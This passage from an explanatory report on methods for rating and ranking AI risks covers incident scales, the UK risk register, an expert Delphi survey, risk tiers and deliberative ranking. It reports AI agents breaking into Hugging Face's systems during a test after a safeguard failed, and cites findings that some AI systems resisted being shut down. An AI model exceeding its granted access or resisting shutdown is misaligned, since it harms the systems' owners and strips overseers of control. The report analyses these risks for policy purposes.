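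According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The evidence will appear in a forthcoming article. Until then, the claim is hard to interpret, because two experts may not agree closely. The HFACS studies suggest another reason for caution. Most incidents probably cause only two or three of the 13 harms, so a model and an expert could both choose "negligible" for ten of them, disagree about the other three and still agree on 77% of the ratings. The article would be most useful if it reported agreement separately for the harms that the model or the expert rated above "negligible".

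"Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot leaked medical records but nobody has asked the patients how they were affected, the psychological harm is recorded as negligible. Aviation's "unknown" category would be more accurate.

### What incident records miss

The tracker's team warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. A fraud victim may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, while a deepfake of a celebrity gets dozens of articles. Comparing the recorded incidents with the risks in the published literature shows which subjects are over- and under-represented. Simon Mylius produced the automatic classifications in the right-hand column, which cover 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

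| MIT label | Share of published risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main cause | 41% | 71% |
| Occurs before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
| Human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms | 26% | 4% |

The last row is probably low because these harms tend to be gradual. If law firms hire fewer junior staff each year because AI drafts their contracts, there is no single event to report. The MIT scale rates individual incidents and explicitly leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. A government that set its budget by incident counts would spend almost nothing on these risks. Labour statistics and surveys are better sources of data on gradual harms.

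Near misses are absent for a different reason. The database has only 22 incidents from before deployment. Developers presumably see many more faults than that in testing, but they have little reason to publish them, and nobody else knows about them. American aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976, when NASA began running a confidential reporting scheme. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty, and analysts learn about errors that never caused an accident. A similar scheme for AI developers would need to protect honest reports without excusing reckless tests.

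A record of past incidents is also weak evidence about events that have not happened yet. Suppose that AI systems have been in wide use for five years without a catastrophe. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.6 a year, so it would be compatible with one catastrophe every two years. More capable systems may also raise the rate, which would make the record even weaker evidence about the future.

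### What a severity scale for AI would need

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of the MIT scale because it did little damage but worried many experts. Going by the names of the levels and the reported facts, its ratings for four of the 13 harms would probably be:

| Kind of harm | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Negligible | No reports of injuries |
| Psychological | Negligible | The agents attacked computer systems, not users |
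| Property damage | Negligible or one level higher | The agents compromised systems at two companies, which may or may not count as damage |
| Financial loss | One level above negligible | Both companies had to investigate and make repairs, but neither is known to have lost a large sum |

A small bank fraud could get the same scores. The scores are correct as a measure of harm, but they don't reflect why the break-in caused alarm. A safeguard failed, and the agents acted without anyone directing the individual steps. An AI scale therefore needs a separate rating for safeguards, like the one in INES. Under a similar rule, the break-in could reach Level 3, "serious incident".

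INES is hard to apply to AI because its ratings depend partly on how bad the accident would have been if every safeguard had failed. Nuclear engineers can estimate this because they know how much radioactive material a reactor contains. Experts disagree widely about what escaped AI agents could do, so they would also disagree about the rating. It seems better to rate only what investigators can check: how many safeguards failed, whether the developer noticed before the victim did, and whether anyone could stop the system at once and did so.

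The scale would also need a rule for what counts as one event. A thousand frauds with the same cloned voice might be one serious incident or a thousand minor ones. Japan's regulator similarly had to choose whether to rate its reactors together or separately. The public description of each level should match its technical threshold. Someone other than the developer should set the final rating, preferably with reviewers from other countries.

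Unlike INES, an AI scale should cover malicious acts, since they make up over a quarter of the recorded incidents. Excluding them would also make ratings depend on facts that nobody has at first. The Hugging Face break-in would have been excluded while it looked like a crime, then included once OpenAI acknowledged the agents. A provisional rating of "Level 2 or higher, cause unknown" would have been accurate throughout.

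## Rating likelihood and severity

The nuclear event scale and the MIT tracker rate harm that has already happened. A national risk register covers events that may never happen, so officials must estimate how likely each one is as well as how bad it would be. Both estimates are difficult to make for AI risks, and the usual ways of recording them can add errors.

### How the UK rates its risks

The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary groups.

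For each entry, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of an event that remains plausible once they set aside highly unlikely variations. They score its impact on several dimensions, such as deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services, and combine the scores into one rating. They then estimate how likely the scenario is within a set period. For a deliberate attack, they consider whether anyone wants to carry it out, whether the attackers are capable of it and how vulnerable the target is. These are the bands in the 2025 edition:

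| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The columns for deaths and cost match fairly well. British officials value preventing one death at a little over £2 million when they appraise road schemes. A hundred deaths are therefore equivalent to more than £200 million, and both score 3.

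Suppose officials wrote an entry for an AI system that corrupts hospital records. They might assume that the fault has a 2% chance of happening, lasts a week, causes 50 deaths and costs £300 million. The entry would score 3 for both impact and likelihood. If they assumed that the fault lasted a month, its impact might rise to 4 and its likelihood fall to 2. The rating describes one scenario (one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets), not the whole risk. A hospital manager can use it to decide how many paper forms to stock. It is less useful to a minister comparing faulty hospital software with floods, because the result depends partly on which scenario the officials picked for each.

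### Where the register places AI

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The 2025 edition treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. In February 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, who said that the government keeps all the risks under review, that the 2025 register calls AI a chronic risk, and that the government's Chronic Risks Analysis also covers it.

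The next edition came out on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. Defence Online (2026) reports that it has seven new risks, including interference in British democracy and several cyber threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists new scenarios for attacks on digital infrastructure, water supplies and police systems. Another covers a mass IT failure like the one in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. According to Defence Online, AI matters mainly because it makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

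The term "chronic" suits gradual harms, such as law firms hiring fewer junior staff, but it poorly describes a sudden event like the Hugging Face break-in. The label matters because officials don't give chronic risks a likelihood band or a worst-case scenario that emergency planners can rehearse.

A separate entry for an attack by AI agents seems worthwhile, alongside the chronic heading for slower harms. The register already has a scenario for water, and if the taps run dry, people need bottled water whether a hacker or an AI agent caused the failure. But ending an attack by AI agents might require someone to find out which developer's agents are responsible and persuade that developer to shut them down. Nobody would practise that step in an exercise about a human attacker.

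### Cox's critique of the risk matrix

The register plots its scenarios on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Risks in the top right corner are likely and severe, so they usually get attention first. Companies and governments use matrices because a busy committee can take in a single colour-coded page.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that the squares can mislead. A matrix treats all the risks in one band alike, however wide the band is, and separates risks that lie just on either side of a boundary. As a result, it can rank two risks in the wrong order. Here are two invented risks on the British scale:

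| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths | Position on the matrix | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system misdirects ambulances | 6% | 210 | Likelihood 4, impact 4 | 12.6 |
| Criminals use AI to attack a water plant | 4.5% | 950 | Likelihood 3, impact 4 | 42.75 |

The ambulance failure ranks higher because its impact score is the same and its likelihood score is one point higher. But the water attack is only slightly less likely and would kill more than four times as many people, so its expected death toll is over three times as high. Even someone who shares Kaplan and Garrick's dislike of multiplying probability by consequence would probably deal with the water attack first.

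Cox found that errors of this kind can be systematic when severe risks tend to be rare. One of his examples rates probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1, each divided at 0.5. A risk that is low on both scales is rated "low", and one that is high on only one scale is rated "medium". Each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, so more severe risks are less likely. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is "medium", though their product is only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is "low", though its product is about 0.14. Every "medium" risk in this example is smaller than every "low" one, so using the ratings to pick the larger risk would be less accurate than picking at random.

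AI risks may well follow a similar pattern, since small frauds happen daily and a catastrophic loss of control has never happened. The highest severity band on the British matrix, like Level 7 of the nuclear scale, has no upper limit, so an AI failure that killed 2,000 people would get the same severity rating as one that killed two million.

Cox advised using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. A simple improvement is to print the estimated likelihood and impact, with their ranges, beside each square. Anyone who has put a risk in the 1–5% band has already made a rough estimate, so publishing it takes little extra work.

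### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The British register does not rate AI risks against one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They used a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their ratings after seeing other people's reasons.

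The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the panel's ratings and unsigned comments, and could change their answers. They came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so the number eligible to rate a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

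For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by late 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
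| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues report these results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

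| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

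Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

The order of the top five is uncertain because their average severities differ by only 0.05 and their intervals overlap. The intervals measure only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they would not reveal an error that the whole field shares.

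Average severity is also a questionable way to rank the risks because the levels, like FMEA scores, are only ranks, and one step up can mean going from 99 casualties to as many as a million deaths. Suppose an expert is certain that one risk will cause substantial harm, and thinks another has an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Both risks average 3, although only the second could be a catastrophe. The choice of measure also affects the published list. The panel gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than the figure for false information, but that risk did not make the top five by average severity.

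The survey also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The panel rated AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. It gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These answers could help a government assign owners in a risk register. However, the experts rated responsibility as a whole, without separating who can act from who should. For example, a cloud computing company might be able to cut off a dangerous model without being the right body to decide when to do it.

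### What the Delphi percentages mean

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a figure such as 21.5% is the average belief of a panel, not a frequency like the failure rate of a pump. They nevertheless argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite American guidelines for dams. The comparison is a good reason to take the panel's concern seriously, but it doesn't make the panel's estimates as reliable as those of dam engineers, who can draw on records of past failures and calculations about particular structures.

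The experts specialise in AI risks and have no proven record as forecasters. Some nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Letting people rate only their own subjects makes the ratings better informed but may also raise them, since people often study what worries them.

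Saeri and colleagues also showed every expert all 24 risks and asked for up to three top concerns, which provides a partial check on the specialists' ratings. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%, so concern about these risks was not limited to specialists in them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but only twentieth by severity. Either the severity scale fails to capture something about it, or many people worry about it without knowing the subject well.

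The categories overlap as well. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A note in the paper admits this, although the supplement says the taxonomy was designed to have mutually exclusive categories. A reader should therefore not add up the percentages. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

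$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

At the other extreme, the catastrophes might all be descriptions of the same few disasters, in which case the combined chance could be little higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

The definition of "catastrophic" causes even more difficulty, because a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are far from equal. Economists compare such harms with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. American agencies use values a little above $10 million. At $10 million per life,

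$$1{,}000{,}000 \text{ deaths} \times \$10 \text{ million} = \$10 \text{ trillion}$$

At $10 million per death, a million deaths would be worth 100 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The threshold itself is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which the physical scale rates only as severe. With the lower British value, a million deaths would still be worth more than 25 times the financial threshold.

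A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. This may help explain why the estimated likelihoods for environmental harm and unemployment stay above 10% even with mitigations. An expert could easily imagine either of them costing that much without expecting mass deaths. At the severe level, a financial loss of $100 million counts the same as an authoritarian takeover. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to measure.

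The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers objected that some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. A loss of that size would fall into the gap if counted over one year but reach the catastrophic threshold over five.

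Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario vague because they worried that a specific budget would influence the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary guidelines and another strict licensing. The estimated chances of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, perhaps partly because those had further to fall. The panel did not rate particular remedies or their costs, so a government can't tell from these figures where its money would do most good.

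A better version of the survey could include separate questions about a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the collapse of democracy. It would take longer to complete, but a minister could see which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

### The forecasting tournament's lower figures

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced much lower estimates. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of these.

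Much of the difference could come from the definitions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi threshold. A financial loss alone did not count. Someone could consistently believe there is a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of 800 million deaths. The tournament also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had seen much less of what AI can do.

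The definitions may not account for the whole difference. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a few years, but those records are weak evidence of how well they forecast unprecedented events.

Saeri and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, but this gives only weak support because the question's threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs and its threshold for money is twice as high. To find out whether specialists and forecasters disagree, a government would have to ask both groups the same question.

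### Scenarios for underwriters

When probabilities are this uncertain, analysts can work on the scenarios first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to assessing AI risk is that nobody can list the possible catastrophes. People also tend to judge future dangers by the worst they have already seen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

Their model is an American exercise for insurers that cover terrorism. It describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb spreads radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. No such attack has happened, but each insurer has to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills.

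Carpenter and colleagues propose a recurring process for rating AI risks. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what could have prevented them. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process to add more stories. Because the two teams work independently, the underwriters should be less attached to a good story than its writers are.

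The calculation starts from a standard insurance model. If $N(t)$ is the number of events up to time $t$, and $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$, the total loss is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

The simplest version calculates the expected annual loss by multiplying the average number of events a year by the average loss per event. If a country has ten large AI frauds a year, costing $20 million each, an analyst who looks only at past events will expect losses of $200 million a year. A scenario team then describes an AI agent that shuts down the payment system, which underwriters expect to happen once every 50 years at a cost of $30 billion. Including this scenario adds $600 million a year, which makes the expected loss four times as high even though no new event has occurred.

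The same process can ease fear. A vague prediction that AI will destroy the economy is hard to price, but if the story has definite steps, an underwriter can point to the one that seems implausible. Carpenter and colleagues hope their method will reduce both complacency and overreaction.

Tversky and Koehler found that people tend to judge an event more likely when it is described in detail, even though each added detail makes the event less likely. The exact bombing in the Atlanta exercise has almost no chance of happening, so an underwriter must decide how many similar attacks it stands for. Two underwriters could give very different estimates because they grouped the attacks differently.

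The insurance precedent is also incomplete, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise assume that the bomb explodes and estimate only the losses. They know the value of the buildings they insure, but they have no comparable records for estimating how often AI agents will shut down a payment system. Carpenter and colleagues accept that people will fail to imagine some catastrophes. Their method still seems useful for finding out what a disaster would cost and which safeguards are missing, but its probabilities deserve less trust.

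### Common risk tiers

A regulator may need to set requirements for a developer before anyone has agreed on a precise probability of harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The paper proposes sorting AI systems into tiers of expected harm, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. A system in the lowest tier might need only routine monitoring, while a developer could not release a system in the highest tier.

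They suggest three ways to assign a tier, depending on the evidence:

- **By estimated harm**, where likelihood and severity are measurable. Cyberattacks may suit this approach, because organisations already report many of them and minor attacks will probably come before major ones.
- **By scenario**, where numbers would be too uncertain. If a harmful scenario happens in full, the system goes in the highest tier, and if only parts of it appear, it goes in a lower one.
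- **By capability**, where even scenarios are impractical. The tier then depends on what the system can do in tests.

Developers have mostly used capability tests because they are relatively simple. But a test may show only the minimum that a system can do, and the harm also depends on who uses the system and how well defended their targets are. A model that finds weaknesses in old software is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals still run that software. Caputo and colleagues therefore want bodies such as government AI safety institutes to supply threat information that developers don't have.

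Common tiers would have developers commit themselves before a profitable product is ready, and governments could use them to combine risks across developers. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% annual chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 9.6%. Each developer might consider its own 1% acceptable, but only someone who sees all ten estimates on the same scale can judge whether the public would accept the combined risk.

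The main weakness is that uncertain estimates fit badly into tiers with sharp boundaries. If an assessor's best estimate is 1% but the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, the system might belong in any of several tiers. A developer that wants to release it has a reason to choose the most favourable tier. Caputo and colleagues also illustrate their tiers with a matrix, in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Cox's objection applies to this matrix too, although Caputo and colleagues want each square to be based on numbers.

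A common standard could also spread a mistake to every company that uses it. Caputo and colleagues recognise that the science is immature and want to leave room for innovation. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the units and reporting first, so that people can compare companies' estimates, and settle the boundaries later. The boundaries are a political choice about how much danger people will accept, and Caputo and colleagues note that companies currently make most of that choice themselves.

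### Reducing vulnerability

A government can also prepare for harm without predicting which event will cause it. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), published on the OECD's AI website, presents a short guide for policymakers written with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide recommends making society less vulnerable, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course as knowledge improves. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) similarly argues that governments should aim for a society that can withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

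This approach is appealing because one precaution can help against many causes, including some that nobody has listed. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better prepared for an AI agent's attack, a criminal's attack or a faulty update. Officials can act without first deciding which is most likely, or whether the AI agent's attack counts as misuse or malfunction. According to Régis and colleagues, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so AI failures could now harm more organisations.

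The approach does not remove the need for probabilities, but it often makes rough ones sufficient. Suppose a backup system costs £2 million a year and would reduce the loss from a failure from £100 million to £20 million. It saves £80 million each time it is needed, so it pays for itself if the chance of a failure from any cause is above

$$\frac{2}{80} = 2.5\% \text{ a year}$$

Experts who put the chance at 5% and 30% disagree widely, but the hospital should buy the backup on either estimate. If their estimates were 1% and 5%, the decision would depend on which was right, and the hospital would need better evidence. A government that prepared for every risk without asking whether it was likely enough to justify the expense would soon run out of money.

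Backups can also share a weakness, as the two pumps in the nuclear example did. A bank that keeps a backup AI supplier gains little if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

Preparation may also move the cost to the wrong people. If a developer releases an unsafe system and hospitals pay for the backups, the developer has less reason to make it safe. The Delphi panel thought users and the public were the most vulnerable but should not bear most of the responsibility. A levy on developers could pay for some of the preparation, though it would be hard to set fairly without estimating how much risk each one creates.

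Resilience helps least against irreversible harm. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but no recovery plan would help after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. For those outcomes, a government has to rely on prevention, such as a tier in which developers may not release a system or continue training it. However, experts know least about the probabilities needed to set that tier.

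## How experts and non-specialists deliberate over a shared list

Specialists can estimate how many people an AI failure might kill, but they have no special authority on whether 50 deaths are worse than an election whose result nobody trusts. A government has to take a view on that before it can rank the risks. Since the 1990s, risk researchers have worked on ways for experts, officials and members of the public to go through the same list together.

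### Analysis and deliberation

In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council described the principle behind many of these methods in *Understanding Risk*. The committee distinguished analysis, which answers factual questions with methods that other experts can repeat, from deliberation, in which people discuss a problem, raise concerns and weigh reasons. Agencies had usually completed the analysis first and then explained the results to the public. The committee recommended an analytic-deliberative process, in which the two alternate throughout. Participants draw on the analysts' findings in their discussions, which then determine what the analysts study next.

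A careful study can answer the wrong question. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency brought water companies, state officials and environmental groups together to negotiate limits on the by-products of chlorine, some of which may cause cancer. During the talks, the negotiators realised that using less chlorine could leave more disease-causing microbes in the water, and that nobody had good data on how common those microbes were. They therefore agreed on a programme that required large suppliers to collect this data.

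The benefits agency that summarises claimants' letters with a language model could use the process in the same way. Its engineers might report that 2% of summaries contain a serious error. A claimants' charity might then ask whether the errors mostly affect people who write in a second language. The charity has no way of measuring this itself, and the engineers had no particular reason to check until it asked. If they find an error rate of 8% for those letters, the discussion may move from buying a better model to having a caseworker read certain letters in full.

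### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh turned this principle into a procedure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, object that most earlier rankings used widely varying categories and attributes, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible. An attribute is a feature on which people can compare risks, such as deaths per year. In later versions, the method works like this:

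1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories that meet the usual criteria, such as not overlapping.
2. They choose the attributes. Some are measurable, like money lost, and others are not, like how far people can control their own exposure.
3. They write a short summary sheet on each risk, always in the same format.
4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
5. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. The organisers calculate what order of risks would follow, and the participant compares it with the first ranking.
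6. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
7. Each participant ranks the risks once more in private, so that anyone who gave way in the discussion can dissent.

The calculation in the fifth step is easiest to see in a simplified version with three risks and three attributes. For each attribute the organisers put the risks in order, with 1 as the worst. If $r_{jk}$ is the position of risk $j$ on attribute $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the participant gives that attribute, the score is

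$$S_j = \sum_k w_k \, r_{jk}$$

and the lowest score marks the risk of greatest concern.

| Risk | Deaths (weight 0.6) | Money lost (0.3) | Lack of personal control (0.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Attack on the payment system | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

Suppose the participant had ranked fraud first because a relative lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, but the calculation ranked it last. The disagreement is useful because it can reveal either that the relative's story had too much influence or that the participant cares about something none of the attributes covers, such as humiliation. The participant is free to reject the score because, like FMEA scores, it ignores how far apart the risks are.

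### Tests with managers and the public

Florig and colleagues built a test case around a fictitious American middle school with 22 health and safety risks, from lightning to school bus accidents. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, then tried the method on 218 risk managers. The managers' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with rankings calculated from the risks' attributes. The managers were also highly satisfied with how their groups had reached decisions and with the rankings.

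Individuals and groups did not always agree on which attributes mattered most, but they ranked the risks similarly. This is encouraging for a government, which rarely needs its citizens to agree on reasons. But consistency and agreement were lower for the risks that Morgan and colleagues call high-variance.

Other teams have since repeated the exercise with members of the public and with government decision-makers. They measure agreement by averaging the correlations between every pair of participants' rankings. A value of 1 would mean that everyone chose the same order, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated.

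| Subject and place | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, American risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Environmental risks to people and wildlife, United States | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Environmental risks, United Arab Emirates | 0.17–0.52 | 0.45–0.93 |
| Environmental risks, a Chinese city | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, three American groups | 0.29, 0.44 and 0.15 | 0.77, 0.54 and 0.54 |

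The test in China matters because the method might have depended on American habits of discussion. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, a 2010 discussion paper, describes how five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten hazards. The researchers chose China because earlier work had found that Americans and Chinese differ greatly in thinking and social organisation, in ways that bear on decisions.

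### The homeland security workshops

The last row of the table comes from Lundberg and Willis, who held three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica in the autumn of 2012. They paid 26 members of the public $100 each for five to six hours. The participants ranked ten hazards using 17 attributes. The researchers drew on more than 400 reports and publications to write a four-page sheet on each hazard. The first page gave a summary and a table of attributes, and the rest explained how the hazard causes harm, who is exposed and what people already do about it.

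| Hazard (five of the ten) | Average final rank | Rank in each group | Rank by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5 | 3, 1, 6 | 2 |
| Oil spill | 8 | 8, 8, 7 | 9 |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 10 |

Nuclear terrorism divided the groups most. Some participants thought it unlikely because only a state has ever used nuclear weapons in war. Others thought that weapons always spread in the end. The sheets could not resolve this disagreement because the estimates for a nuclear attack had the widest range of the ten risks. Estimates for most serious AI risks are similarly uncertain, so ranking them may well produce more disagreement than ranking storms and oil spills.

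Participants' rankings moved closer together, but this could have come from learning or from giving in to the group. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated their satisfaction with their group's ranking at 4.8 and the group's encouragement of different opinions at 5.2. Their rankings also remained as closely related to the consequences described in the sheets, or became more so. In a statistical comparison, though, the group's ranking had almost twice as much weight in people's final answers as their own first ranking (0.66 against 0.36). In one of the three groups, the rise in agreement could have been due to chance.

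None of this fully rules out conformity. Discussion can also pull a group towards the view most members already hold. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change and other disputed subjects. The groups in liberal Boulder became more liberal and those in Colorado Springs more conservative, while disagreement within the groups shrank. An organiser who recruits only technology enthusiasts, or only people who have lost work to AI, would probably see a similar shift.

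Lundberg and Willis also looked for local bias. People in Santa Monica, where earthquakes are a real danger, did not rank them significantly higher than people in Pittsburgh, but with 26 participants the test could easily have missed a difference. They later compared the method with a nationally representative survey, which asks for quick judgements, and found evidence that the method works as intended.

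*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Department of Homeland Security compared cross-border threats ranging from terrorism to invasive species. The department needed more than a ranking, which shows that one threat is more serious than another but not whether it is a hundred times as serious or only slightly more so. It therefore added a step that turned the ranking into a scale of how serious the threats were relative to each other. A minister dividing a budget between AI fraud and AI cyberattacks would need the same step.

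### A sample sheet for an AI risk

A summary sheet on an AI risk has to separate what people know from what they dispute, because there are few statistics to fill the usual table. The example below, on loss of control, draws on the *Preliminary Report* that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in July 2026. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it found evidence that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

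**Losing control of an AI system:** *people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts by itself.*

| Question | Known | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it happened? | In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and people later stopped them | Whether this was a loss of control, since people had set the task and granted the access | How many similar events companies have kept to themselves |
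| How bad could it be? | Nobody reported deaths or injuries in July | Whether more capable agents could cause a catastrophe | The largest loss that is realistic |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | None has happened so far | Experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing one by late 2030, but they counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe | Any rate based on past cases |
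| Can individuals protect themselves? | A hospital can keep paper records, but a patient can do little | Who should pay for such precautions | Whether backups would work against an agent that adapts |
| How good is the science? | No method guarantees that agents obey | How well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | Whether today's safeguards would hold against more capable agents |

A reader with no technical training could use this sheet to rank loss of control against fraud. Another writer might make different choices in the table, such as what to put first. Beginning with the July break-in makes the risk seem familiar, while beginning with the lack of any catastrophe would make it seem remote. Readers are most likely to remember the 17% figure, so the definition it relies on belongs in the same cell.

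Analysts also get their next tasks from the "unknown" column, as the National Research Council's principle requires. If participants say they cannot rank the risk without knowing how many events companies have kept quiet, the government has a reason to set up confidential reporting.

### Boundary objects and plain names

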